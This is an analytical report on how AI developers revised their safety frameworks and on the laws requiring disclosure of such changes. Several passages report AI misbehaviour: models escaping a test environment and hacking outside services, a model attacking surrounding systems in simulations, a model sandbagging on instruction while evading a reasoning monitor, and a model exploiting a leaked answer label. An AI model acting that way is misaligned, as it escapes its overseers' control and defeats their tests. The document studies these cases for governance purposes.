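OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both rewritten their safety policies before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. They changed which dangers they track as well as where the thresholds lie. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking its models' ability to persuade people, while DeepMind added a threshold for it five months later.

### From four grades to two thresholds

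OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded four categories of risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI (2023) planned to grade every model before and after adding safeguards, and promised to release only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps only the High and Critical grades and uses them to describe what a model can do, regardless of its safeguards.

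| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Risk after safeguards is Medium or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
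| Condition for further development | Risk after safeguards is High or lower | A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development too |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the evaluations | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible |

OpenAI's old rule against releasing models above "medium risk" applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could therefore already release a model with dangerous abilities if it brought the risk down to Medium, for example by restricting the model to trusted customers. Fortune (2025) made the change in policy look bigger than it was by reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above "medium risk".

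OpenAI gave up a written pass mark. In cybersecurity, for example, Medium meant that a model made attackers more productive at key tasks, perhaps saving them more than half their time. "Sufficiently minimize" has no comparable definition. OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, whose members it appoints. Both had the same roles under the first version, but then they had a grade to apply.

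OpenAI had a good reason to change how it judged safeguards. It had planned to repeat its capability tests on the protected model, but it now called that approach flawed. The test score can be misleading because banning abusive accounts makes a model safer without changing the score, and training the model to refuse can lower the score without stopping users who know how to get around the refusals. OpenAI's explanation for dropping the Low and Medium grades is weaker. It wrote that they "were not operationally involved" in its work, although Medium had been the highest grade at which a model could be released.

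The change log lists twelve changes but leaves out the weaker promise on outside audits and a change in testing. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test versions of each model that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for the misuse in question. The 2025 version includes fine-tuning only for models whose weights OpenAI will release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, publicly criticised the omission of the testing change from the log at the time.

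### Some thresholds rose and others fell

OpenAI also gave High and Critical new general meanings. A High capability significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical one creates a new way of causing such harm "with no ready precedent". The effect on individual thresholds varied.

| Ability | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help | Critical if the model can do it "across all software projects" | Critical if it can do it in many hardened, real-world critical systems | Easier to reach |
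| Helping someone with no training to make a known biological or chemical weapon | Critical | High | Harder to reach Critical |
| Helping an expert to develop a new but less dangerous biological or chemical threat | High | Not covered explicitly | Harder to reach High |
| Automating AI research | Critical if the model can do research fully autonomously, such as finding and checking one way to double computing efficiency | Critical if the model is a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Harder to reach Critical |

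The cybersecurity change is a clear improvement. No tester could check all software, so a threshold that required it might never have been met.

The biology change follows from the new definitions, because giving more people access to a known weapon doesn't create a new kind of threat. But in 2023, OpenAI was worried about that wider access. If a model could guide any untrained adult through making a known weapon, the old rules would have required safeguards during development to bring the risk down from Critical. The same model needs High safeguards under the new rules.

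The research threshold rose furthest. OpenAI's example is a step like the one from its model o1 to o3, taken in four weeks instead of about twenty. Anthropic's threshold requires only twice the normal pace, or 81-fold growth in effective computing in its worked example. With the same normal growth of 9-fold a year, OpenAI's five-fold pace would give

9⁵ ≈ 59,000-fold

growth if it lasted a year. OpenAI does have a lower threshold, High, for a model as useful as giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. But High requires only security controls, while Critical restricts development itself.

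OpenAI had previously covered self-improvement under "model autonomy", along with a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. In 2025 it kept self-improvement as a tracked category and made the other parts "research categories", which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. It said it did this because the parts need different tests and its account of the dangers from autonomy was still immature. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list, saying that it couldn't fully study them without classified information and that anyone building one would still need scarce material. Anthropic gave readers no such explanation when it removed the same weapons from its thresholds.

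The autonomy change looked riskier by July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Under the 2023 policy, a model was Critical if it could "self-exfiltrate", or copy itself out of the company's control. The breakout doesn't prove that these models could do that, but it would have been a reason to test them against this threshold, which OpenAI no longer had.

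### Do the five criteria exclude persuasion?

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause meets five criteria:

- plausible: there is an identifiable way for AI to cause it;
- measurable: tests can closely track the potential for harm;
- severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
- net new: it could not have happened on that scale, at that cost or through those people with the tools of 2021;
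- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria and cited its definition of severe harm, but it did not assess persuasion against each criterion.

Persuasion is clearly measurable, because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot or a human and then compare what they believe or do. The danger also looks new. OpenAI pointed out in 2023 that strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation, while a model could produce equally persuasive content at almost no cost.

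Severity is harder to show. A manipulated election may do great damage to a country without killing anyone or causing a measurable economic loss, so OpenAI's definition mostly excludes it.

But the old category covered much more than political opinion. OpenAI rated a model Medium if it was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. A Critical model might persuade bank staff to transfer the bank's reserves or laboratory staff to release a pathogen. Such harm would be plausible, severe, sudden and new. The criteria therefore justify dropping Medium persuasion but not Critical persuasion.

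OpenAI also applied the criteria less strictly to self-improvement, which it still tracks even though faster research harms nobody directly. OpenAI argues that rapid progress could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. A similar argument would apply to a machine that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything.

Even if persuasion failed the criteria, OpenAI could have made it a research category, which is for abilities that don't meet the criteria but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm". OpenAI did keep parts of the old persuasion category within other research categories. Social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information, is now under long-range autonomy, and deception is under undermining safeguards.

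OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its public rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It also argues that many of the problems have to be solved by society. These measures may work well against known kinds of abuse, but none requires OpenAI to measure how persuasive a new model is before release. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, said at the time that removing persuasion from the framework was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive.

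OpenAI stood to gain from abolishing the persuasion category. In 2024 it had rated o1 Medium for persuasion, one grade below the level that would have blocked release without better safeguards. That is a reason for suspicion, but o1 was also rated Medium for weapons, and OpenAI kept its biological and chemical thresholds. On a fair reading, OpenAI had a principled reason to narrow the persuasion category but never gave an adequate reason for abolishing it.

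### If a rival goes first

The 2025 version added a clause for cases in which another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that type of capability, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival's release has changed the risk.
2. It judges that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
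3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune described OpenAI as willing to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. That is possible under the clause, but only with some safeguards. The clause's conditions concern how far OpenAI may loosen its protections, while those in Anthropic's later policy concern when to delay.

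The condition about overall risk still allows risk to build up across developers. Suppose one careless release raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 4%, and four other developers then loosen their safeguards, each adding half a percentage point. Each can argue that its own contribution is small, but together they raise the chance to 6%. The condition about staying more protective limits how far safeguards can fall, because two companies can't keep dropping below each other's safeguards while each remains the safer one. But it still lets OpenAI come close to the standard of the least careful developer.

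OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. Its statements about Astra, the model for which it would have been most tempted to do so, describe stronger safeguards and don't mention any adjustment. This omission is fairly good evidence that OpenAI made no adjustment, because the clause requires it to acknowledge one publicly.

But OpenAI's advisory group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models, when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. That part of the policy does not require a public acknowledgement. A rival's release could therefore influence how much protection OpenAI considers sufficient without anyone invoking the clause.

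### "We cannot rule out" Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of strong test results. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

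OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) on models the company planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Forlini writes that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, and that its policy had committed it to pausing at the Critical level.

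However, the two-week pause is weak evidence that the threshold worked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The restrictions on Astra that began on 7 August are better evidence, because OpenAI tied them directly to its finding.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first.

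### What changed for Astra

OpenAI kept its April 2025 definition. A model meets it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

The evidence was strong but not conclusive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes experiments in which experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. In 29 hours, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

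The table compares Astra with OpenAI's previous leading model. The security company Irregular ran the first three tests.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| The hardest tasks in that test | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Long attacks with many steps, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Breaking software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

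OpenAI accepted the verdict, although it could have disputed it. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI could have cited that finding and argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems.

The wording OpenAI chose in 2025 made the burdensome Critical verdict more likely in this case. Under the 2023 version, Astra would clearly not have met the condition about "all software projects". It could have been rated Critical only under the other condition, about new attacks on hardened targets, which was the same in both versions.

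OpenAI also restricted Astra before it had firm evidence that the model had crossed a threshold. This matched the more cautious standard in Anthropic's ASL-3 rule, which counts a model as over a threshold until tests rule it out. OpenAI's own policy doesn't state that standard, though it does require extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

The largest change was in the safeguards, because OpenAI had not written the Critical standard in advance. The 2025 policy describes security controls for High models but not for Critical ones, and requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified them. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the policy before any model reached the Critical level. When Astra reached it, OpenAI defined new requirements over several weeks while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI could argue that this training ran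 only under rules it had already set, and that on 7 August it had not yet found Astra to be Critical. On a strict reading of the policy, though, it should have stopped development until the standard was complete.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of its new safeguards, used extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing it monitored. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. In a test of attempts to get harmful cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

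Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. When testers told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, a monitor reading their reasoning caught Sol nearly every time but caught Astra in less than 11% of cases. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra had secretly underperformed without instructions, but concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried. That weakens any finding that Astra falls below a threshold, including OpenAI's finding that it was below High in self-improvement.

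Another weakness of that finding is that OpenAI defines High self-improvement by how much a model helps researchers, but tested Astra on tasks such as fixing bugs in experiments and speeding up the training of small models. Astra solved 78% of the debugging tasks, below the warning level OpenAI had set. Comparing researchers' output with and without Astra would have been a better test of whether it met the definition.

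OpenAI handled a change to its biology tests more openly. It retired two tests for Critical capability, added three and published Astra's results on all of them. Astra fell short of Critical on both the old and new tests, so the change didn't affect the verdict. OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in one of the retired tests. The test was meant to hide how many of five proteins would bind to a target, but some earlier versions of Astra inferred the number from a software label containing "single_true".

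### A rewrite after the threshold

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching Critical thresholds. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current version. It released Astra before publishing the rewrite, which appears to have remained unpublished as of late November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, explains how the company contains, tests and monitors its models from training to release. A separate governance framework from May covers legal requirements and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, according to OpenAI (2026).

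Rewriting the policy after a model has crossed a threshold invites suspicion, but the Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI a good reason to do it. Before the incident, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools, and it would have needed to fix that whether or not Astra was Critical. The new policy will be easier to trust if OpenAI keeps the April 2025 cyber threshold or publishes Astra's rating under both the old and new thresholds.

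It is also unclear who will do the work. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The 2023 policy gave that team duties, including a monthly report to the leadership and the board. The 2025 version does not assign the team any duties by name, so OpenAI could have disbanded it without violating the policy.

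### DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, each describe an ability that could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections.

| Version | Main changes to the levels |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seven levels, covering autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research |
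| February 2025 | One level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons replaces two for biology; levels for a model's ability to undermine human control replace the one for autonomy |
| September 2025 | New level for harmful manipulation; one cyber level replaces two |

In 2024 DeepMind had two biology levels, one for helping non-experts develop known threats and another for helping experts develop new ones. In 2025 it merged them into a single level that covered more kinds of weapon but concerned people with few resources. A model that could help a well-funded expert design a new pathogen would have reached one of the 2024 levels but might not reach the 2025 one. OpenAI kept that danger in its Critical threshold.

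DeepMind also rewrote its autonomy level to focus on a different danger. In the 2024 version, a model reached the level if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself. The 2025 version instead covered models that understood their situation well enough, and could act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. A model inside Google could do that without renting a server, so the new level covered a danger that the old one missed. But the ability to spread on its own was no longer enough for a model to reach any level.

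DeepMind changed both of its levels for AI research in February 2025. In 2024 it had given tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of the lower level. It replaced this with progress substantially faster than in the past, which is harder to check. The higher level had required a model to automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. The new wording only required it to automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the cost of human labour, which is easier to reach. The change to the higher level is some evidence that DeepMind wasn't simply raising its thresholds to keep its models below them.

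DeepMind has also written that its adoption of these protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This gives DeepMind more freedom than OpenAI has under its own clause, which sets four conditions.

### One company adds what another removed

In September 2025, DeepMind added a level for models that could be misused to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing additional harm on a severe scale. DeepMind based the level on its research into how AI manipulates people, and promised more work on measuring the risk.

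DeepMind also used a severe-harm test but still included manipulation. It set the threshold at the point where the harm becomes severe, which excludes ordinary persuasive writing. OpenAI could have done the same by keeping only its old Critical grade. OpenAI's severity requirement explains why it narrowed the category, but DeepMind's example suggests that OpenAI did not have to remove it.

The two decisions are not exact opposites, because persuasion differs from manipulation. A chatbot that changes someone's mind with accurate facts and good arguments is persuasive, but most people wouldn't call that harmful. OpenAI's 2023 grades measured how effective a model's content was, whether or not it was honest. DeepMind's term excludes some harmless cases, but its testers have to decide which influence is harmful and which situations are high-stakes, and two teams could reasonably disagree.

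It was also easier for DeepMind to add a high threshold than it would have been for OpenAI to keep a graded scale on which its models were already at Medium. The addition will be better evidence of DeepMind's intentions once one of its models approaches the threshold and the company has to decide what counts as a substantial change in someone's beliefs.

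## Laws that require developers to publish and justify changes

Before 2026, AI developers in the United States decided for themselves how much to explain when they changed their safety policies. California began requiring an explanation on 1 January 2026, under SB 53. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice that shows how to meet their duties under the AI Act.

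| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Changes covered | "Material" modifications | "Material" modifications | Any update |
| Developer's duty | Publish the new framework and a justification | Publish the new framework and a justification | Record how and why the framework changed, and show it to the EU's AI Office |
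| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days to notify the AI Office |
| Who can act | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Limits on content | No minimum standard | No minimum standard | State of the art, with "acceptable" risks |

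### California asks for a reason, not a good one

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

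The Act, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines twelve terms but not "material modification". Doubling a threshold would presumably count, and correcting a spelling mistake would not. Cases in between, such as Anthropic's April 2026 "clarification" of its research threshold, are harder to classify. A developer that sees an edit as a clarification might not publish a justification, and the Attorney General would then have to persuade a court that the change was material.

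The Act doesn't set a standard for the justification either, or assign any agency to review it. In an analysis of an earlier version, the California State Assembly noted that the bill did "not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans, and the final Act has no minimum standard for thresholds. A developer may therefore raise a threshold for a weak reason as long as it publishes the reason. A dishonest reason is legally riskier, because the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

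The deadline also allows a change to take effect before anyone outside the company knows about it. A developer could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model the next day that would have crossed the old threshold, and still meet the deadline by explaining the change on 31 March. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases the model, so an attentive reader might notice the change earlier. Anthropic has made a stricter voluntary promise to publish each new version of its RSP by the day it takes effect.

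California has also planned for its own definitions to go out of date. A limit based on computing power may miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model or company meets the definition. Companies can comment, but they don't control the process as they do for their own thresholds.

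### New York adds an office that can write rules

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, before the original had applied to anyone. The amended law closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

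New York's rule on changes is the same as California's, and it also leaves "material" undefined. However, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one. A more detailed framework should make changes easier to spot.

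New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* authorises the office to write rules and to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Its rules might specify which changes count as material, which California's Act leaves to developers and the courts.

Both state laws may face a federal challenge. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes these two laws as possible "prime targets".

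### Europe asks for more but publishes less

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety rules for models that pose "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Code covers every update to a developer's framework, so it doesn't need to define a material change. Each new version needs a version number, a date and a log of how and why it changed. The developer must give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming the update.

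Developers must also assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that a framework is no longer adequate or that they aren't following it. A serious incident or a material change in a model's abilities could be such a reason. The assessment must describe any cases in which the developer failed to follow the framework and explain why.

Unlike the American laws, the Code limits what a change can contain. The framework must remain at least "state-of-the-art", and the developer must justify its risk tiers and decide whether each model's risks are acceptable before going ahead. The AI Office therefore has grounds to object to a change even when the developer has fully disclosed it. But developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the effect of these limits depends largely on how firmly the Office challenges those criteria.

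The developer must also estimate in the framework when a model will exceed the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. If a developer expected to reach the next tier in June and raised that tier's threshold in May, officials could compare the change with the forecast.

The public may not see any of this. The relevant commitment is to publish summaries of frameworks "as necessary" (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, unofficial online edition). California's rule gives the public more information about a change than the EU's rule, which gives more to regulators.

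The Code is optional, and following it isn't conclusive proof that a developer has obeyed the AI Act. The fines in the table are for breaking the Act, so a missing log entry would matter mainly as evidence of a violation. These fines could still be far larger than the American ones. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, 3% is €300 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. The Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules for new models since August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

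### Two sets of documents

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep a legal framework separate from their better-known voluntary policy.

| Company | Voluntary policy | Document for SB 53 | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 |

Anthropic said in December 2025 that the RSP would describe what it considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI similarly reserves the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is also a public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. OpenAI published it almost five months after SB 53 took effect and did not say in its announcement which document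 had met the California requirement until then.

There is a good argument for keeping two documents. SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, so a company that put its most ambitious goals there could be fined for missing them. With a separate policy, it can aim higher without that risk, but its most ambitious promises are then in the document that is legally easier to change.

If the duty covers only the document that a company has chosen as its compliance framework, Anthropic could change a voluntary threshold in its RSP without having to justify the change under California law, as long as it left the framework alone.

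But the Attorney General could argue otherwise from the Act's wording. The Act defines a framework by its content, as documented procedures to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fairly describes the RSP. It also requires the framework to cover the thresholds a developer actually uses. If a company uses its voluntary thresholds to decide whether to release a model, those thresholds arguably belong in the legal document too, and changing them would mean changing that document.

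Anthropic partly addresses this in a footnote to its RSP. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and deals with SB 53's definition separately. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

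The difference in definitions doesn't help Anthropic much with weapons, because an attack severe enough to concern the RSP would almost certainly kill more than 50 people. It matters more for automated AI research, because faster research could lead to any of the dangers in the Act but isn't one of them. A court could therefore decide that California's duty covers Anthropic's weapons thresholds but not its research threshold, which the company has rewritten more often.

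The gap is probably narrower in Europe. Signatories must keep the description of their risk management up to date, including the tiers they use and the safeguards each tier requires. If a developer changes its voluntary policy in a way that alters how it decides on tiers or safeguards, its EU framework should change as well.

OpenAI may soon test these rules. The top cybersecurity tier in its governance framework is almost identical to the Critical threshold in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which it is rewriting. If OpenAI raised only the voluntary threshold, its published commitment under California law would still contain the old one, and it would have two thresholds for the same danger. OpenAI has promised to keep the governance framework current with its policies for meeting the two laws. A board committee oversees material updates, and OpenAI will publish them with its justifications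 within 30 days. Its legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are needed.

### Dangers that remain in the legal documents

The legal frameworks cover some dangers that the companies had removed from their voluntary policies. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, but harmful manipulation is one of the four risks in its governance framework, probably because the EU Code requires every signatory to assess manipulation.

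OpenAI sets no threshold for manipulation in this document. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. The document nominally covers nuclear and radiological weapons too, but its higher weapons tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. No result on a manipulation or nuclear test could therefore move a model into a higher tier. The EU rules may have led OpenAI to discuss manipulation again, but OpenAI hasn't yet set a threshold at which it must act.

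### Anthropic's February rewrite under the California rule

Anthropic replaced its RSP on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and dropped its promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready. A major change so soon makes a useful test of the law. When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework in December, it wrote that the law ensured safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

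Anthropic published the new policy and explained the main change in a blog post. If the RSP had been its legal framework, Anthropic would have easily met the 26 March deadline for doing this. But the pause promise was in a policy that Anthropic itself classes as voluntary, so the law didn't require this openness. Anthropic therefore deserves credit for the openness, which is only weak evidence that the law works.

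SB 53 might not have required Anthropic to explain why it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its framework, the omission that GovAI noticed. The Act requires "a justification for that modification", but a company could argue that one general reason covers a whole rewrite. Anthropic justified its May 2026 change to a weapons threshold in a single clause, and even that could arguably satisfy the Act.

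The RSP and the compliance framework came to cover different risks. The framework described in the December announcement covered cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, but Anthropic left all of these out of the RSP's thresholds in February. The RSP's change log doesn't mention a matching change to the framework, and Anthropic had a legal reason not to make one, because SB 53 includes those dangers in its definition of catastrophic risk. Someone who read only the RSP could conclude that Anthropic no longer managed nuclear risk.

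The Act did not require Anthropic to file the new policy with the state. Developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but they only have to publish their frameworks.

### How a violation would come to light

Since January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to sue a developer that doesn't publish a justification for changing its safety framework, but New York's cannot do so until 2027. California's law, SB 53, doesn't require the Attorney General to report on how developers change their frameworks, so the public might not learn of an inquiry that ended without a lawsuit.

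Employees may be the best source of evidence, because an outsider can compare two published versions but can't tell whether staff have started applying a threshold differently. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report their company to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information about these reports every year. Those summaries could show whether staff are raising concerns but may be too general to reveal which company changed its rules.

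## Design features that make opportunistic revision harder

The laws in California, New York and the EU require developers to document changes to their safety frameworks. They don't require a developer to report how its newest model would have fared under the old threshold, but a developer could add that requirement to its own policy. The table lists nine such design features and the problem each one addresses.

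| Feature | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| State the construct apart from the test | A new subject under an old name |
| Number every version and publish a full redline with reasons | Edits that outsiders miss |
| Double scoring | A moved line that hides a crossing |
| Freeze the rule while a verdict is pending | A rule changed to fit a result |
| Stricter approval for loosening than for tightening | Gradual weakening |
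| An outside judge with access to the evidence | Verdicts that suit the developer |
| Amend consequences separately from definitions | Lighter duties hidden in a redefinition |
| Retire a label instead of reusing it | Claims that trade on what a word used to mean |
| Log reinterpretations | New verdicts under unchanged text |

All nine features have drawbacks, and a determined developer could get around any one of them. Conservationists, economists and medical researchers have years of experience with several of them.

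### A line that moves from 70 to 80

Suppose a company must add safeguards when a model scores 70 on a test of some dangerous ability. Its first model scores 60. Its next model scores 75, but by then the company has raised the threshold to 80. It accurately reports "not crossed" both times. Double scoring would require the company to report both models' results against both thresholds, which would show that the second model crossed the original threshold of 70.

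| | Old line: 70 | New line: 80 |
|---|---|---|
| First model, score 60 | **Not crossed** | Not crossed |
| Successor, score 75 | Crossed | **Not crossed** |

The successor crossed the old threshold, so it avoided the extra safeguards only because the company raised the threshold. The company may have been right to raise it, for example if it had discovered that a model scoring 70 gives no more help than a search engine. But it would now have to defend a change that affected whether the model needed extra safeguards, and readers would know which ones the old threshold would have required.

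Only continued use of the old threshold reveals the crossing. Applying the new threshold to past models does not, because it fills in the right-hand column, which also contains "not crossed" twice.

Double scoring takes little work when only the threshold has changed, because the company only compares one score with two numbers. If the test has changed too, the company must run both tests, and the old one may have leaked or become too easy. Some thresholds are descriptions, such as the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, and applying an old description to a new model takes skilled judgement.

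A company could evade double scoring by raising the threshold twice, from 70 to 76 and then to 80, before it tests the successor. If it compared the successor's score of 75 only with the latest two thresholds, it would again report "not crossed" under both. The comparison should therefore use the threshold that applied to the last model the company judged. The company could also lower the successor's score to 68, below all three thresholds, by allowing it fewer attempts at each task. Double scoring therefore has to cover test conditions as well, as ARC Prize found when it began reporting results under two setups for the latest numbered version of its benchmark.

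The company can stop using the old threshold once a model has crossed it and the company has published that result, since more capable successors will presumably cross it too.

### Changes in the world and changes in the rules

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) classifies species by extinction risk on its Red List. A species can move from Endangered to the less serious category of Vulnerable because its population has grown. It can also move because biologists counted it more accurately, split it into two species or rewrote the criteria. IUCN (2024) requires assessors to record the reason for each move with a standard code, and to call a change "genuine" only if the real change was large enough to cross the threshold by itself.

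In one of its examples, the estimated population of a species rises from 150 to 400, crossing the boundary of 250 between Endangered and Vulnerable. If the known population grew to 350 and biologists discovered another 50 animals, the change counts as genuine. If the known population grew only to 200 and biologists discovered another 200, the change counts as "new information", because the species should have been Vulnerable all along.

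These codes prevent a lot of misreading. *Downlisting and recovery of species assessed by the IUCN* (Lin, Fuller and colleagues, 2025) found that only 5–33% of each year's category changes between 2007 and 2024 were genuine. A reader who took every change as a real change in a species' condition would have been wrong at least two-thirds of the time. The bird index described in *Measuring Global Trends in the Status of Biodiversity* uses only genuine changes to calculate its trend.

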